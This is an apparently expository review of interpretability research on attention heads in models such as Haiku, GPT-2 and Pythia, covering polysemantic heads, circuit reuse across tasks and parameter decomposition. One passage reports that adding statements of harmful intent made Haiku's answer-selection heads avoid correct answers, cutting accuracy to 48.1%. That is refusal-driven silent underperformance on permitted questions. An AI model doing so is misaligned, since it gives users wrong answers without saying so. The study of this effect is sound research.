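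They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most pairs only moderately changed the probability of a line break from its original 0.79. A few, such as ">>" and "||", lowered it much more, and most of these looked like code or delimiters. Studying the heads on other data had revealed a way to make the model fail at the original task. Still, a head that starts counting at "@@" is measuring the length of a line, so this behaviour fits the label.

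Luger and colleagues found that one of the line-width heads also has uses that don't fit. They describe three behaviours:

- **Line breaks:** the head attends from a line break to an earlier one, as the label suggests.
- **Years:** the tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into "1" and the other three digits. In "1776", the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words:** the tokenizer also splits many long words. In "interpretability", the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".

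In the PCA plots, these behaviours form distinct clusters for the queries, the keys and the outputs. Luger and colleagues coloured the points using simple rules about the tokens, and didn't use those rules to compute the plots. They report that few of the examples they looked at fell outside the three behaviours. They are "fairly confident" that the head is polysemantic, and the evidence supports them, although they give no counts. Unlike the follow-up team with head 1.4, they didn't ablate the head in each situation, so it is unclear how much the model depends on each behaviour.

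It is less certain that the head has three separate roles. Handling years and handling split words could both be cases of joining pieces that the tokenizer separated. But Luger and colleagues found that the features that interact most strongly with a years feature through the head's weights were all about years. If the head had one general mechanism for joining pieces, features for word fragments should probably have appeared too. Line breaks are harder to describe this way, so the head has at least two roles on either view.

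A stricter test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has done this for the line-width head, although methods such as the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* split attention layers into smaller parts. A head can be polysemantic without superposition, and Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether this head's behaviours are in superposition.

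When the researchers tested the years behaviour by putting every year into a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions had suggested that it would respond to any year from 1000 to 1999, because they paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the particular three digits that followed. The researchers don't explain the cutoff. The tokenizer can't be the whole reason, since it splits 1987 in the same way as 1986.

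Researchers can't easily find such a gap by reading passages in which a head is active, because those passages show where the head attends and not where it fails to. Attribution has the same limitation if researchers apply it only to those passages. The gap became visible because Luger and colleagues had a rule precise enough to yield a prediction about 1987.

They found this head without much searching and expect there are more like it. Four heads, chosen partly because they were interesting, can't show how common such heads are. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that Neuronpedia now has HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. These pages could support a wider survey, at least of early layers, where a reader can often recognise separate behaviours from the tokens alone.

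### The answer-selection head

The idea behind the label "answer selection" comes from Kamath and colleagues' study of multiple-choice questions. They asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Their explanation had three main steps:

1. The model copies information about the letter "B" to the token "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
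3. At the end of the prompt, a feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question matches the "correct answer" feature. A small group of heads attends to "1945" and copies the information about "B".

They tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and adding it to A or C, and report that the experiments supported the mechanism. They couldn't explain in detail how the model recognises 1945 as correct. Choosing where to attend is the hard part of this task, as Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues had pointed out in *Progress on Attention*, since a head only has to copy once it attends to the right option.

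Both this study and the one that introduced the label allowed that the heads may have roles other than answer selection. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role on the prompt being studied, and say they generally don't expect them to have only that role on other text. They also found that a constant part of the heads' queries favours correct answers even when the model doesn't need to answer a multiple-choice question. In Anthropic's research notes of November 2025, Goel and colleagues defined an answer-selection head as a head for which answer selection is "at least one mechanism" it implements.

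Goel and colleagues found another mechanism in the same heads. They added statements of harmful intent to 129 multiple-choice questions, and Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. A query feature for refusing a request and offering an alternative interacted negatively with key features for harmful content, which made the heads less likely to attend to the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features, so the heads' weights influence attention in at least two separate ways.

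When Luger and colleagues examined one answer-selection head on ordinary text, none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. The tokens gave only a vague idea of what the head was doing, and the PCA plots showed one continuous cloud. Attribution was more informative, showing that in every example they checked, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token, much as an induction head does. The QK circuit matched features for content marked as relevant with features indicating that the model was about to produce such content.

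The examples included a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. These examples involved completely different features. For instance, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore have one general role, or many roles that follow the same template.

Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that those weights mapped to a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but outside multiple-choice questions. These features were nearly perpendicular to one another in the residual stream, so the head's weights were making them similar. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but a head that reads only the first number gets 1 from both. They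 found the same pattern among the query features.

This is the best evidence that the head has one role, because it concerns how the head's weights treat the features and doesn't depend on a person seeing a resemblance between the passages. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head is monosemantic, but they aren't fully convinced. They analysed only a handful of examples, didn't survey the head systematically, and don't have a description precise enough to check against the rest of the data.

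Evidence from other models also suggests that "correct answer" may be too narrow a description, even for multiple choice. The post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models on prompts that listed the options before the question. A transformer can't use later tokens when it processes earlier ones, so it generally couldn't mark an option as correct before seeing the question. The models chosen for the experiment still answered at least 90% of these questions correctly, and the heads with the largest direct effects on the answer were nearly the same as when the question came first.

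This doesn't rule out the mechanism in Haiku. The post measured only direct effects, and the same heads could use a "correct answer" feature when one is available and something else when it isn't. But when the options come first, it is hard to see how the model could have marked the right one as relevant in advance. If Haiku's answer-selection head also works on such prompts, its description would have to be even more general, something like "copies earlier content that fits what the model needs to produce".

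### A precise rule that covers only some of the data

The fourth head is in the middle layers, and its strongest attention mostly involves names of places, with some people and teams. The examples didn't fit the initial interpretation that it connects things that belong together. In one passage, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets" to Kidd, although he is best known for playing for the Nets.

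Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences to find out why. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi and not to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only non-European country in the list. These results suggested that the head suppresses attention between members of the same set.

They tested the idea on 185 sentences, each of which said that five cities were in one country when only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the other four. A head that ignored which cities belonged to the country would do this about 20% of the time.

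The head's weights show how it does this. Luger and colleagues compared each country's query with the keys of different cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. They first subtracted the averages across countries and across cities. The mean similarity was −0.47 for cities in the same country and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the similarity between countries and their cities is 0.17, so the head's weights reverse its sign.

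The head can single out the foreign city by suppressing attention to the local ones, without detecting the foreign city directly. If the four local cities each have an attention score of −2 and the foreign city has a score of 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention and each local city gets about 9%.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar mechanism when they asked Haiku to check statements such as "The color of a banana is red". Some heads, which they call discordance heads, attend more strongly when a property doesn't fit, and concordance heads attend more strongly when it does. The same heads seem to check sums such as "18+5=23". Discordance heads also write a signal that the statement is wrong, which later parts of the model use to answer "No". Luger and colleagues' account of same-set suppression covers where the head attends, but not what it writes or how the model uses that output.

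Their rule also covers only part of the head's behaviour on ordinary text. Some of the strongest examples have nothing to do with places. Others involve places all from the same region, with no odd one out. For many examples, the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the rule applied.

In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". This looked puzzling at first, but it fit better once attribution showed that an Ivory Coast feature was interacting with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at "a". The later head was responding to those features, which can't be seen from the token alone.

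When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. Suppression within the same set explains why Zambia's figure is so low, but not why Ivory Coast gets so much more attention than most other countries. Something else must also affect the score, even in this example.

### How general can a single role be?

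Luger and colleagues suspect that a good decomposition of Haiku's attention layers would split the line-width head into three units and keep the answer-selection head as one. The variety of the text can't explain this difference, because the answer-selection head's multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue have no more in common on the surface than the line-width head's years and split words. The PCA clusters aren't enough to explain it either. A head that copies names and numbers in the same way might show two clusters simply because the model represents them differently.

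A better reason is that the answer-selection head's weights seem to treat its different inputs alike. If several features reach a head through the same direction, they affect its attention in the same way, even if people have no word for what the features share. A causal test would be to remove that shared direction from the answer-selection head's keys, which should disrupt multiple choice, sentiment classification and dialogue together. By contrast, removing the directions for years from the line-width head should leave its response to line breaks intact. Luger and colleagues don't report such an experiment. They would also need a baseline for how similar two features have to be to count as sharing a direction, such as the 1,000 random pairs of features that Goel and colleagues used to judge which interactions were unusually strong.

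But a head that uses separate directions doesn't necessarily have separate roles. In the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, two independent matches served one purpose. Luger and colleagues think that some single functions may need many directions, perhaps nearly as many as the head has. So we can't determine how many roles a head has by counting the channels in its weights.

The description of the answer-selection head also has to rule something out, and "copies content that the model has marked as relevant" may not rule out much. If researchers judge relevance by where the head attended, no example can count against the description. The rules for years and places were precise enough to be tested, and both failed, the first at 1987 and the second on much of the ordinary text. The answer-selection head may seem more unified than the others partly because its description hasn't been tested in a comparable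 way.

Luger and colleagues also describe the head more specifically, as helping the model repeat earlier context by identifying which entity the model is about to mention. To test this, a person or a language model could mark the earlier content that each passage is about to repeat, without seeing the attention patterns. The description would be wrong if the head often attended outside the marked content. It would also have to distinguish this head from induction heads and name movers, which repeat earlier content too.

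A general description can pass such tests. For example, "checks whether two things fit together" covers both banana colours and sums, and it leads to predictions about the weights of concordance and discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues found that feature interactions tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. They call their account preliminary, however, and say more work is needed to find out which properties these heads can check.

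*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects more broadly to sorting heads into named types, because this obscures how heads are related and because polysemantic heads don't fit the categories. The rhyming and answer-selection heads in Haiku illustrate the first problem. Both copy what they attend to, but they use different rules to choose it. The labels "induction" and "answer selection" hide that similarity, which separate descriptions of where each head attends and what it writes would show.

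## Heads whose effect changes with the task

Researchers usually label a head after studying it on one task. If the head's effect changes on a second task, it may be performing the same operation on different inputs, as head 10.7 does when it suppresses a wrong word in one sentence and the right name in another. Alternatively, it may have several operations and use a different one in each task, as the line-width head in Haiku seems to.

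A head's weights are fixed, so mathematically it always computes the same function of its input. A single label fits the head only if one short description of that function covers both tasks. The head's effect on the answer isn't enough to determine this, because the effect can reverse while the operation stays the same. Researchers have to find out what the head reads and writes in each task.

### Names and colours in GPT-2 Medium

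In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the IOI circuit with the circuit for a second task, Colored Objects. After a solved example, each Colored Objects prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small was poor at this task, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that it completes IOI sentences with the same kinds of heads.

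Merullo and colleagues ran path patching on both tasks and kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects at each stage. Of the resulting 32 heads, 25 (78%) were important in both tasks. In both, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil"), and mover heads copy a word to the end of the prompt. The circuits differ mainly in the middle. For names, inhibition heads signal which name the mover heads should avoid. For colours, three "content gatherer" heads signal which object the question is about. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours. Doing the same to random heads in those layers had almost no effect.

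The mover heads are good evidence that a head can perform the same operation on different inputs. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 attend to names in one task and to colours in the other, and in both they raise the logit of the word they attend to. "Mover" is therefore a better label for them than "name mover", which fits only the first task.

GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but didn't help, because they spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to divide their attention between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

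The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads would attend. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing it to the wrong answers is bound to help. The downstream effect of the inhibition heads is more informative. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their average contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes are what we would expect from the roles these heads have with names. So the inhibition heads can do for colours what they do for names, but they don't receive the necessary input in the unmodified model.

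### What an overlap between circuits shows

Merullo and colleagues chose Colored Objects partly because its solution looked similar to that of IOI, so 78% is probably not a typical overlap. They found less overlap with two less similar tasks. The circuit for predicting a possible end year for a war that began in, say, 1732 had 18 components, of which IOI shared three and Colored Objects four. The circuit for naming a country's capital had 16 components, and both earlier circuits shared four of them.

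Those four are mover heads, which attend to "France" and raise the logit of "Paris". This counts as moving information only if earlier layers have already written something about Paris at the position of "France". Path patching showed that what the heads read there depends on early MLP layers, which is consistent with this. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the heads themselves convert "France" into "Paris", which would be a second operation.

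Two tasks can also share operations when few of their most important heads overlap. In GPT-2 XL, the ten most important heads for IOI and the ten for Colored Objects were entirely different. Yet five of the IOI heads behaved as movers or negative movers on both tasks. They did the same thing with colours as with names, but other heads mattered more for Colored Objects.

A high overlap can be misleading too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether a circuit matters more for its own task than for others. They used five models and six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For task $A$, they computed a specificity gap:

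$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Here $\Delta_A^B$ is how far accuracy on task $A$ falls when they remove task $B$'s circuit. If removing the addition circuit costs 60 points on addition, and removing each of the other five circuits costs 20, the gap is 40 points. They also measured consistency, the share of the important parts on a single example that belong to the task's common circuit. With one of their two methods for finding circuits, the results were as follows:

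| Parts of the circuit | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

At the level of heads and layers, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. The second method gave a somewhat larger gap of 5.4 points. Li and Subramani conclude that shared components don't have to reflect a shared algorithm, and they mention the 78% overlap as a result that others have read as evidence of one.

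The general point is right, but the numbers mostly describe MLP layers. Each MLP layer counts as one component here, although it contains thousands of neurons. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP layers made up more than 93% of the circuits that the first method found. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the start-of-text token, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task. Merullo and colleagues counted only heads and checked what they did, so the low specificity of whole MLP layers doesn't undermine their account of the mover heads.

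The results suggest that each layer performs several operations. The same layers appear in nearly every circuit, but their important neurons hardly overlap between tasks, except between the two sets of science questions. However, the circuits depend heavily on the method used to find them. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical), the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

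Bayat Makou and colleagues found that differently connected circuits can compute the same thing. To check that their tests could also detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task in which a cue determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised one. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for copying and recall, and the tests detected the difference. However, the tests compare whole circuits, so they can't show whether a single head performs two operations.

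### One operation with changing inputs

A head can perform the same operation on different prompts even when the signals that make it attend to a token change. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced which signals from earlier components make each head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 copies the indirect object whichever name comes first, but the signals that direct its attention to that name differ greatly between the two orders.

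If the indirect object comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal for the second item in a pair. If the indirect object comes first, that signal can't identify it, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the researchers call them suggestive. The researchers also measured the difference between the signals directly, so that finding doesn't depend on the descriptions. Head 9.9 is therefore a "name mover" in both word orders, but it finds the name differently in each.

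A head's output can also vary with the task. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted the outputs of heads in Llama 3.1 8B into words. Head 16.25 produced "cities" on prompts about capitals and "companies" on prompts about which company makes a product. Head 13.22 produced "opposite" for antonyms and "multiple" for plurals. On average, 73% of such heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it.

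Yang and colleagues point out that a head used in several tasks need not function the same way in each. They also showed that the difference in output affects the model's answers. When they added the heads' average outputs on capital-city prompts to a bare prompt such as "Japan:", the model named more capitals correctly, but outputs from currency prompts didn't have this effect. Still, all four examples fit one operation better than several, because a description such as "writes a word for the kind of answer wanted" covers them all. That description hasn't been tested rigorously. A head qualified if one of its ten strongest output words matched a prepared list on at least 10% of a task's prompts, which leaves much of its behaviour unexamined.

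Searching for heads within one task can also make a general function look specialised. In the prompt "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the first sentence makes a model more likely to answer "Tokyo". Earlier research had found that largely different heads cause this distraction for different relations, such as capitals or colours. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search on each of 19 relations in Llama 3.1 8B and also searched for heads that work across all of them.

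Of the 80 heads in the general set, 75 also turned up in at least one search on a single relation. A single-relation set shared about 33 of its 80 heads with the general set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Removing the general set more than offset the average effect of the distracting sentence, while removing 80 heads that the separate searches rarely found offset only 8% of it.

This suggests that a label such as "capital-city distraction head" would often be too narrow, and that many of these heads copy earlier answers regardless of the relation. The relation still mattered, since a set worked best on the one Zheng and Shi had used to find it. They removed many heads at once, so the experiment doesn't show what each head does.

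### The same facts under two instructions

In the experiments above, the content of the prompt usually changed along with the task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) kept the content fixed and changed only the instruction. The prompt states whether each of three connections is present in a small graph: A to B, B to C, and A to C. One instruction is to say whether the two-step path from A through B to C exists, and the other is to say whether A connects directly to C. If the path exists but the direct connection doesn't, the two instructions require opposite answers.

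They tested five open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. In each, they chose three heads at increasing depths, H1, H2 and H3, and one later point in the residual stream. To measure the influence of one site $i$ on a later site $j$, they shifted the output of $i$ up and down and recorded the response at $j$:

$$I_{ij} = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the shift, which was two standard deviations of the site's normal variation. The values $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the activations at $j$ after the upward and downward shifts, measured along the direction that best separates the two instructions. The components between the two sites keep running, so the measure includes effects that pass through them.

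In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 under the path instruction to 0.024 under the direct-connection instruction, while its influence on H2 changed sign. These effects are small. An influence of 0.024 means that shifting H1 by one standard deviation moves H3 by 0.024 standard deviations. The other four models also showed changes.

The first head's influence can change even when its output stays the same. Suppose H1 affects a later site only through one neuron, whose activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + c)$, where H1 supplies $x$ and the instruction determines $c$. With $c = 3$, shifting $x$ from −2 to 2 raises the activation from 1 to 5, so the influence is 4/4 = 1. With $c = -3$, the same shift leaves the activation at zero, so the influence is 0.

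Mohapatra and Bassett also measured each site's importance, meaning how much the model's preference for the right answer falls when they replace the site's output with its average. In four models, the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance did. But the point in the residual stream accounted for almost all of the measured importance, so that pattern could change only a little. When only the three heads were included, the difference was no longer clear in any of the four models.

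### Which fact does a head respond to?

A second experiment gives clearer evidence about the heads themselves. Each prompt contains numbered facts and an instruction that asks about fact 1 or fact 2. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, Mohapatra and Bassett took the average difference between early activations under the two instructions and added it to the model's activations, without changing the prompt. On all 512 prompts where facts 1 and 2 required different answers, each model switched to answering about the other fact. Random changes of the same size never had this effect.

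They then measured how much a head's output changed when a fact went from absent to present. The table gives the average squared change for H3 when the written instruction was always about fact 1.

| Head | Response to fact 1, before and after the edit | Response to fact 2, before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, head 32.7 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, head 32.13 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

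When the question changed, the responses of Gemma's head 32.7 to the two facts swapped almost exactly, as we would expect if the head always carries the answer to the current question. The label "responds to fact 1" would therefore fit it for only one of the questions. Most of the later heads also switched. On a scale from 0 (no shift between the facts) to 1 (a complete shift), the median head in the last third of Gemma's affected layers scored 0.93. The simplest explanation is that earlier layers select the relevant fact and many later heads receive the result.

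This supports the view that each head performs one operation on different inputs, although Mohapatra and Bassett describe it as a change in the components' roles. But the table gives only the size of each response. A head could still write in different directions for the two facts, which would weaken the argument for a single operation. H2 and H3 also each have little effect on the final answer. Restoring either one to its output without the edit reversed less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer.

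The third experiment tests whether knowing the task helps to predict one head's effect on another. For each prompt, Mohapatra and Bassett pushed H2's output in two directions and recorded how H3 responded. From this they estimated a matrix that converts any change in H2 into a predicted change in H3:

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{b_k a_k^\top}{\|a_k\|^2}$$

Here $a_k$ is the change in H2's output along direction $k$, and $b_k$ is the resulting change in H3's. They estimated one matrix before the edit and one after it. They then replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt that differed in one fact, and used the matrices to predict the change in H3. In Gemma, the matrix for the model's current state had a mean squared error 53.6% lower than the average of the two matrices, but in Qwen it was only 5.0% lower.

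The substantial gain in Gemma shows that the same change in H2 can have different effects depending on which question the model is answering. In Qwen, the task made little difference to the prediction. Neither result shows that H2 performs several operations, because the matrix describes only how the rest of the network responds to a given change in H2.

Mohapatra and Bassett fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on graph tasks, then asked the models whether two connections were both present. They added the same change to H2's output with the second connection present and with it absent. The first connection could affect the answer only when the second was present, and H3's mean squared response was then 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen as when the second was absent. H2's effect therefore depends on how later components respond, and a label that includes its effect on H3 would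 need to mention the rest of the prompt, even if H2 always wrote the same thing.

### Heads that oppose the right answer

Some names for heads describe only their effect on the answer, and these are especially likely to be wrong on another task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied heads that are sensitive to the examples in a prompt, using three Pythia models. Each prompt gives four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the sum is above 7", and the model has to label a fifth pair. Wang calls heads that support the right label "writers" and heads that oppose it "cancellers".

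Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule. Before the removal, the models scored only 54.6% to 60.8% on these tasks, where guessing would score 50%. In Pythia 410M, on one type of rule, removing the writers lowered the model's preference for the right label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups barely changed it, because the two effects cancelled.

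Wang then tested the Pythia 410M heads on other tasks. Head 11.4 opposes the right answer under both types of rule, but it seems to slightly support the right answer on antonyms, where removing it lowered that answer's logit by 0.069. On capital cities its effect was close to zero. Removing all six heads that act as cancellers under the first type of rule lowered the logit of the right antonym by 1.56, though the same group still opposed the right answer on capitals.

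Head 11.4 probably doesn't provide most of that support on antonyms. The second type of rule produced a group of three cancellers, including head 11.4, and all three are also in the group of six. Removing just those three had no clear effect on antonyms, so the large effect depends on at least one of the other three heads (10.8, 13.1 and 19.15).

The results don't show whether these heads each perform several operations. Almost all of head 11.4's opposition on the number tasks comes from what it reads at the labels in the examples. Copy suppression might explain this opposition, but it wouldn't easily explain the head's support on the antonym task, because it wouldn't directly raise the logit of a correct antonym that doesn't appear in the prompt.

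The change from opposition to support is also hard to interpret because Wang measured the heads' effect differently in the two settings. On the number tasks, the measure compared the right label with the wrong one. On antonyms and capitals, it was the logit of the right answer alone. Wang acknowledges that the task and the measure changed together. If removing some heads lowers the right antonym's logit by 1.56 but every competing word's logit by 2, the right answer becomes more likely, which would mean those heads were opposing it on antonyms too.

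## Splitting heads into smaller parts in a 67-million-parameter model

If one head can carry out several operations and several heads can share a single operation, the head may be the wrong unit for describing an attention layer. The fullest attempt to find a replacement is *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire. The paper splits every attention and MLP matrix of a small language model into much simpler parts.

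The model has four layers, each with six heads and an MLP, and was trained on the Pile. Of its 67 million parameters, 39 million are in the token embedding table, which the researchers did not split.

### Weights as sums of simple parts

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector. Bushnaq and colleagues write this as a sum over parts:

$$xW = \sum_c (x \cdot v_c)\, u_c + x\Delta$$

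Part $c$ reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. It passes on only one number, $x \cdot v_c$, so it is a rank-one matrix. $\Delta$ is whatever the parts don't cover, and training keeps it small. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Countless sets of parts add up to the same matrix, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It looks for parts of which only a few matter on any one input. A separate network reads the model's activations and gives each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. The method then multiplies each part by a mask:

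$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with importance 1 always stays in full. A part with importance 0 can stay, be partly removed or disappear, depending on $r_c$. Training penalizes high importances and any difference between the masked model's predictions and the original's. It uses both random values of $r$ and values an optimizer has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The optimizer's values give the method its name, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

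The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts and used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at any one token.

Even a rank-one part can have two roles. In some runs, Bushnaq and colleagues saw parts that seemed to serve one computation when $x \cdot v_c$ was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative, much like the toy network that stored two features at opposite ends of one dimension. To discourage this, they added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens $n$ on which a part matters, roughly as $n \log_2(1 + n)$. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms each matter on 100 tokens, with no overlap. The penalty is $2 \times 100 \times 6.66 \approx 1{,}332$ if they are separate parts and $200 \times 7.65 \approx 1{,}530$ if they are combined into one, so training favors keeping them separate.

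### Why the other parts must be removable in any combination

Most circuit searches remove everything outside the circuit at once and check that the model still gives the right answer, so they can miss a pair of parts whose effects cancel. VPD also removes just one of the pair, which changes the prediction, so it has to count both parts as important.

For the prompt "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that still predicts "her" with all the others removed, and found six. These formed two neat pathways, one carrying femaleness forward from "princess" and one detecting the verb "lost". On their own, the six parts gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model. But when an optimizer could restore the other parts in the most damaging combination, the probability fell below 0.0005.

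Requiring the set to withstand such combinations produced a circuit of 150 parts, which kept the probability at 0.443 under the same kind of attack. The six-part circuit can produce the answer, but it leaves out whatever stops the model from predicting something else. The intact model never runs with the optimizer's combinations, though, so some of the 150 parts may matter only in situations that don't arise.

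The stricter test also discourages decompositions with a special part for every kind of input, because those parts would interfere with one another whenever the optimizer turned several on. When the researchers varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count from the one above). Transcoders, which imitate MLP layers with learned features, continued to use nearly all the capacity they were given.

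### Fifteen query parts and six heads

In the second layer, layer 1, the attention matrices split as follows:

| Matrix | Parts in use | What one of them responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 15 | "is", "seems" and other linking verbs |
| Key | 48 | Punctuation, brackets and line breaks |
| Value | 226 | "and", "or", "but" |
| Output | 97 | Titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |

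The layer seems to have few ways of deciding where to attend and many kinds of information to move once it does.

These parts don't belong to particular heads. A model stores the query weights of all six heads side by side in one matrix, so a single query part reads one direction from the residual stream and writes something into every head's query. The score that head $h$ gives to position $j$ from position $i$ is then, apart from a constant scale, a sum over pairs of parts:

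$$s^{(h)}_{ij} = \sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\left(u^{(h)}_{c} \cdot R_{i-j}\, u^{(h)}_{c'}\right)(x_j \cdot v_{c'})$$

Here $c$ runs over the query parts and $c'$ over the key parts, which makes 720 pairs in layer 1. The matrix $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a pair can favor nearby or distant tokens. Only the middle factor differs between heads. If the query part has the value 2, the key part has the value 3, and the middle factor is 0.5 in one head and 0.2 in another, the pair adds 3 to the score in the first head and 1.2 in the second.

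### Head 1.1 and the previous token

Head 1.1 is the layer's previous token head by the usual measure, since it puts more attention on the previous token than any other head in the layer. But only about 60% of its attention goes there, and several of the layer's other heads also attend to the previous token a good deal.

Query part 316 and key part 329 seem to produce this behavior in all of these heads. Both matter at nearly every token (96.7% and 99.8%). Together they raise the scores of nearby tokens and either barely change or lower the scores of distant ones. Both have their largest weights in head 1.1 but also have substantial weights in other heads.

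Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by removing query parts and measuring average attention at each distance. Removing part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the other parts matter on only a fraction of tokens, so removing them would hardly change an average over all tokens. Part 316 also pairs with other key parts, so removing it disrupts more than one behavior. A better test is to subtract only the contribution of the pair 316–329 from the attention scores. The researchers report that this also destroys attention to recent tokens in all the heads where it was moderate or strong, which is good evidence that one mechanism drives previous-token attention across the layer.

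Each head is 128 dimensions wide and the residual stream has 768, so one head can copy only a fraction of the previous token's information. This may be why the model uses several heads to attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that these heads read from and write to. The read directions overlapped about as much as they would for random matrices, or slightly less, and the write directions overlapped slightly more than random. This fits the idea that each head carries a different portion of the previous token's information, but the researchers call the evidence weak.

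### What else head 1.1 attends to

Part of head 1.1's remaining attention comes from pairing the same query part, 316, with key part 119. This key part responds to brackets, punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and", and it matters on 16% of tokens. The pairing directs attention to the boundaries of phrases and sentences.

Almost every head in the layer uses this pair, at different ranges. Head 1.4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to those a few tokens back. The pair's role in head 1.1 is less clear. The weights suggest that the pair is strongest at longer distances, but in the examples it seems mainly to make boundary tokens attend to themselves. The researchers used ablation to test previous-token attention but not this behavior.

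Query part 316 is involved in both behaviors, so identifying the parts isn't enough to identify their roles. This query part is almost always active, and the key part determines what the head attends to. Each query-key pair has a clearer role than the query part alone.

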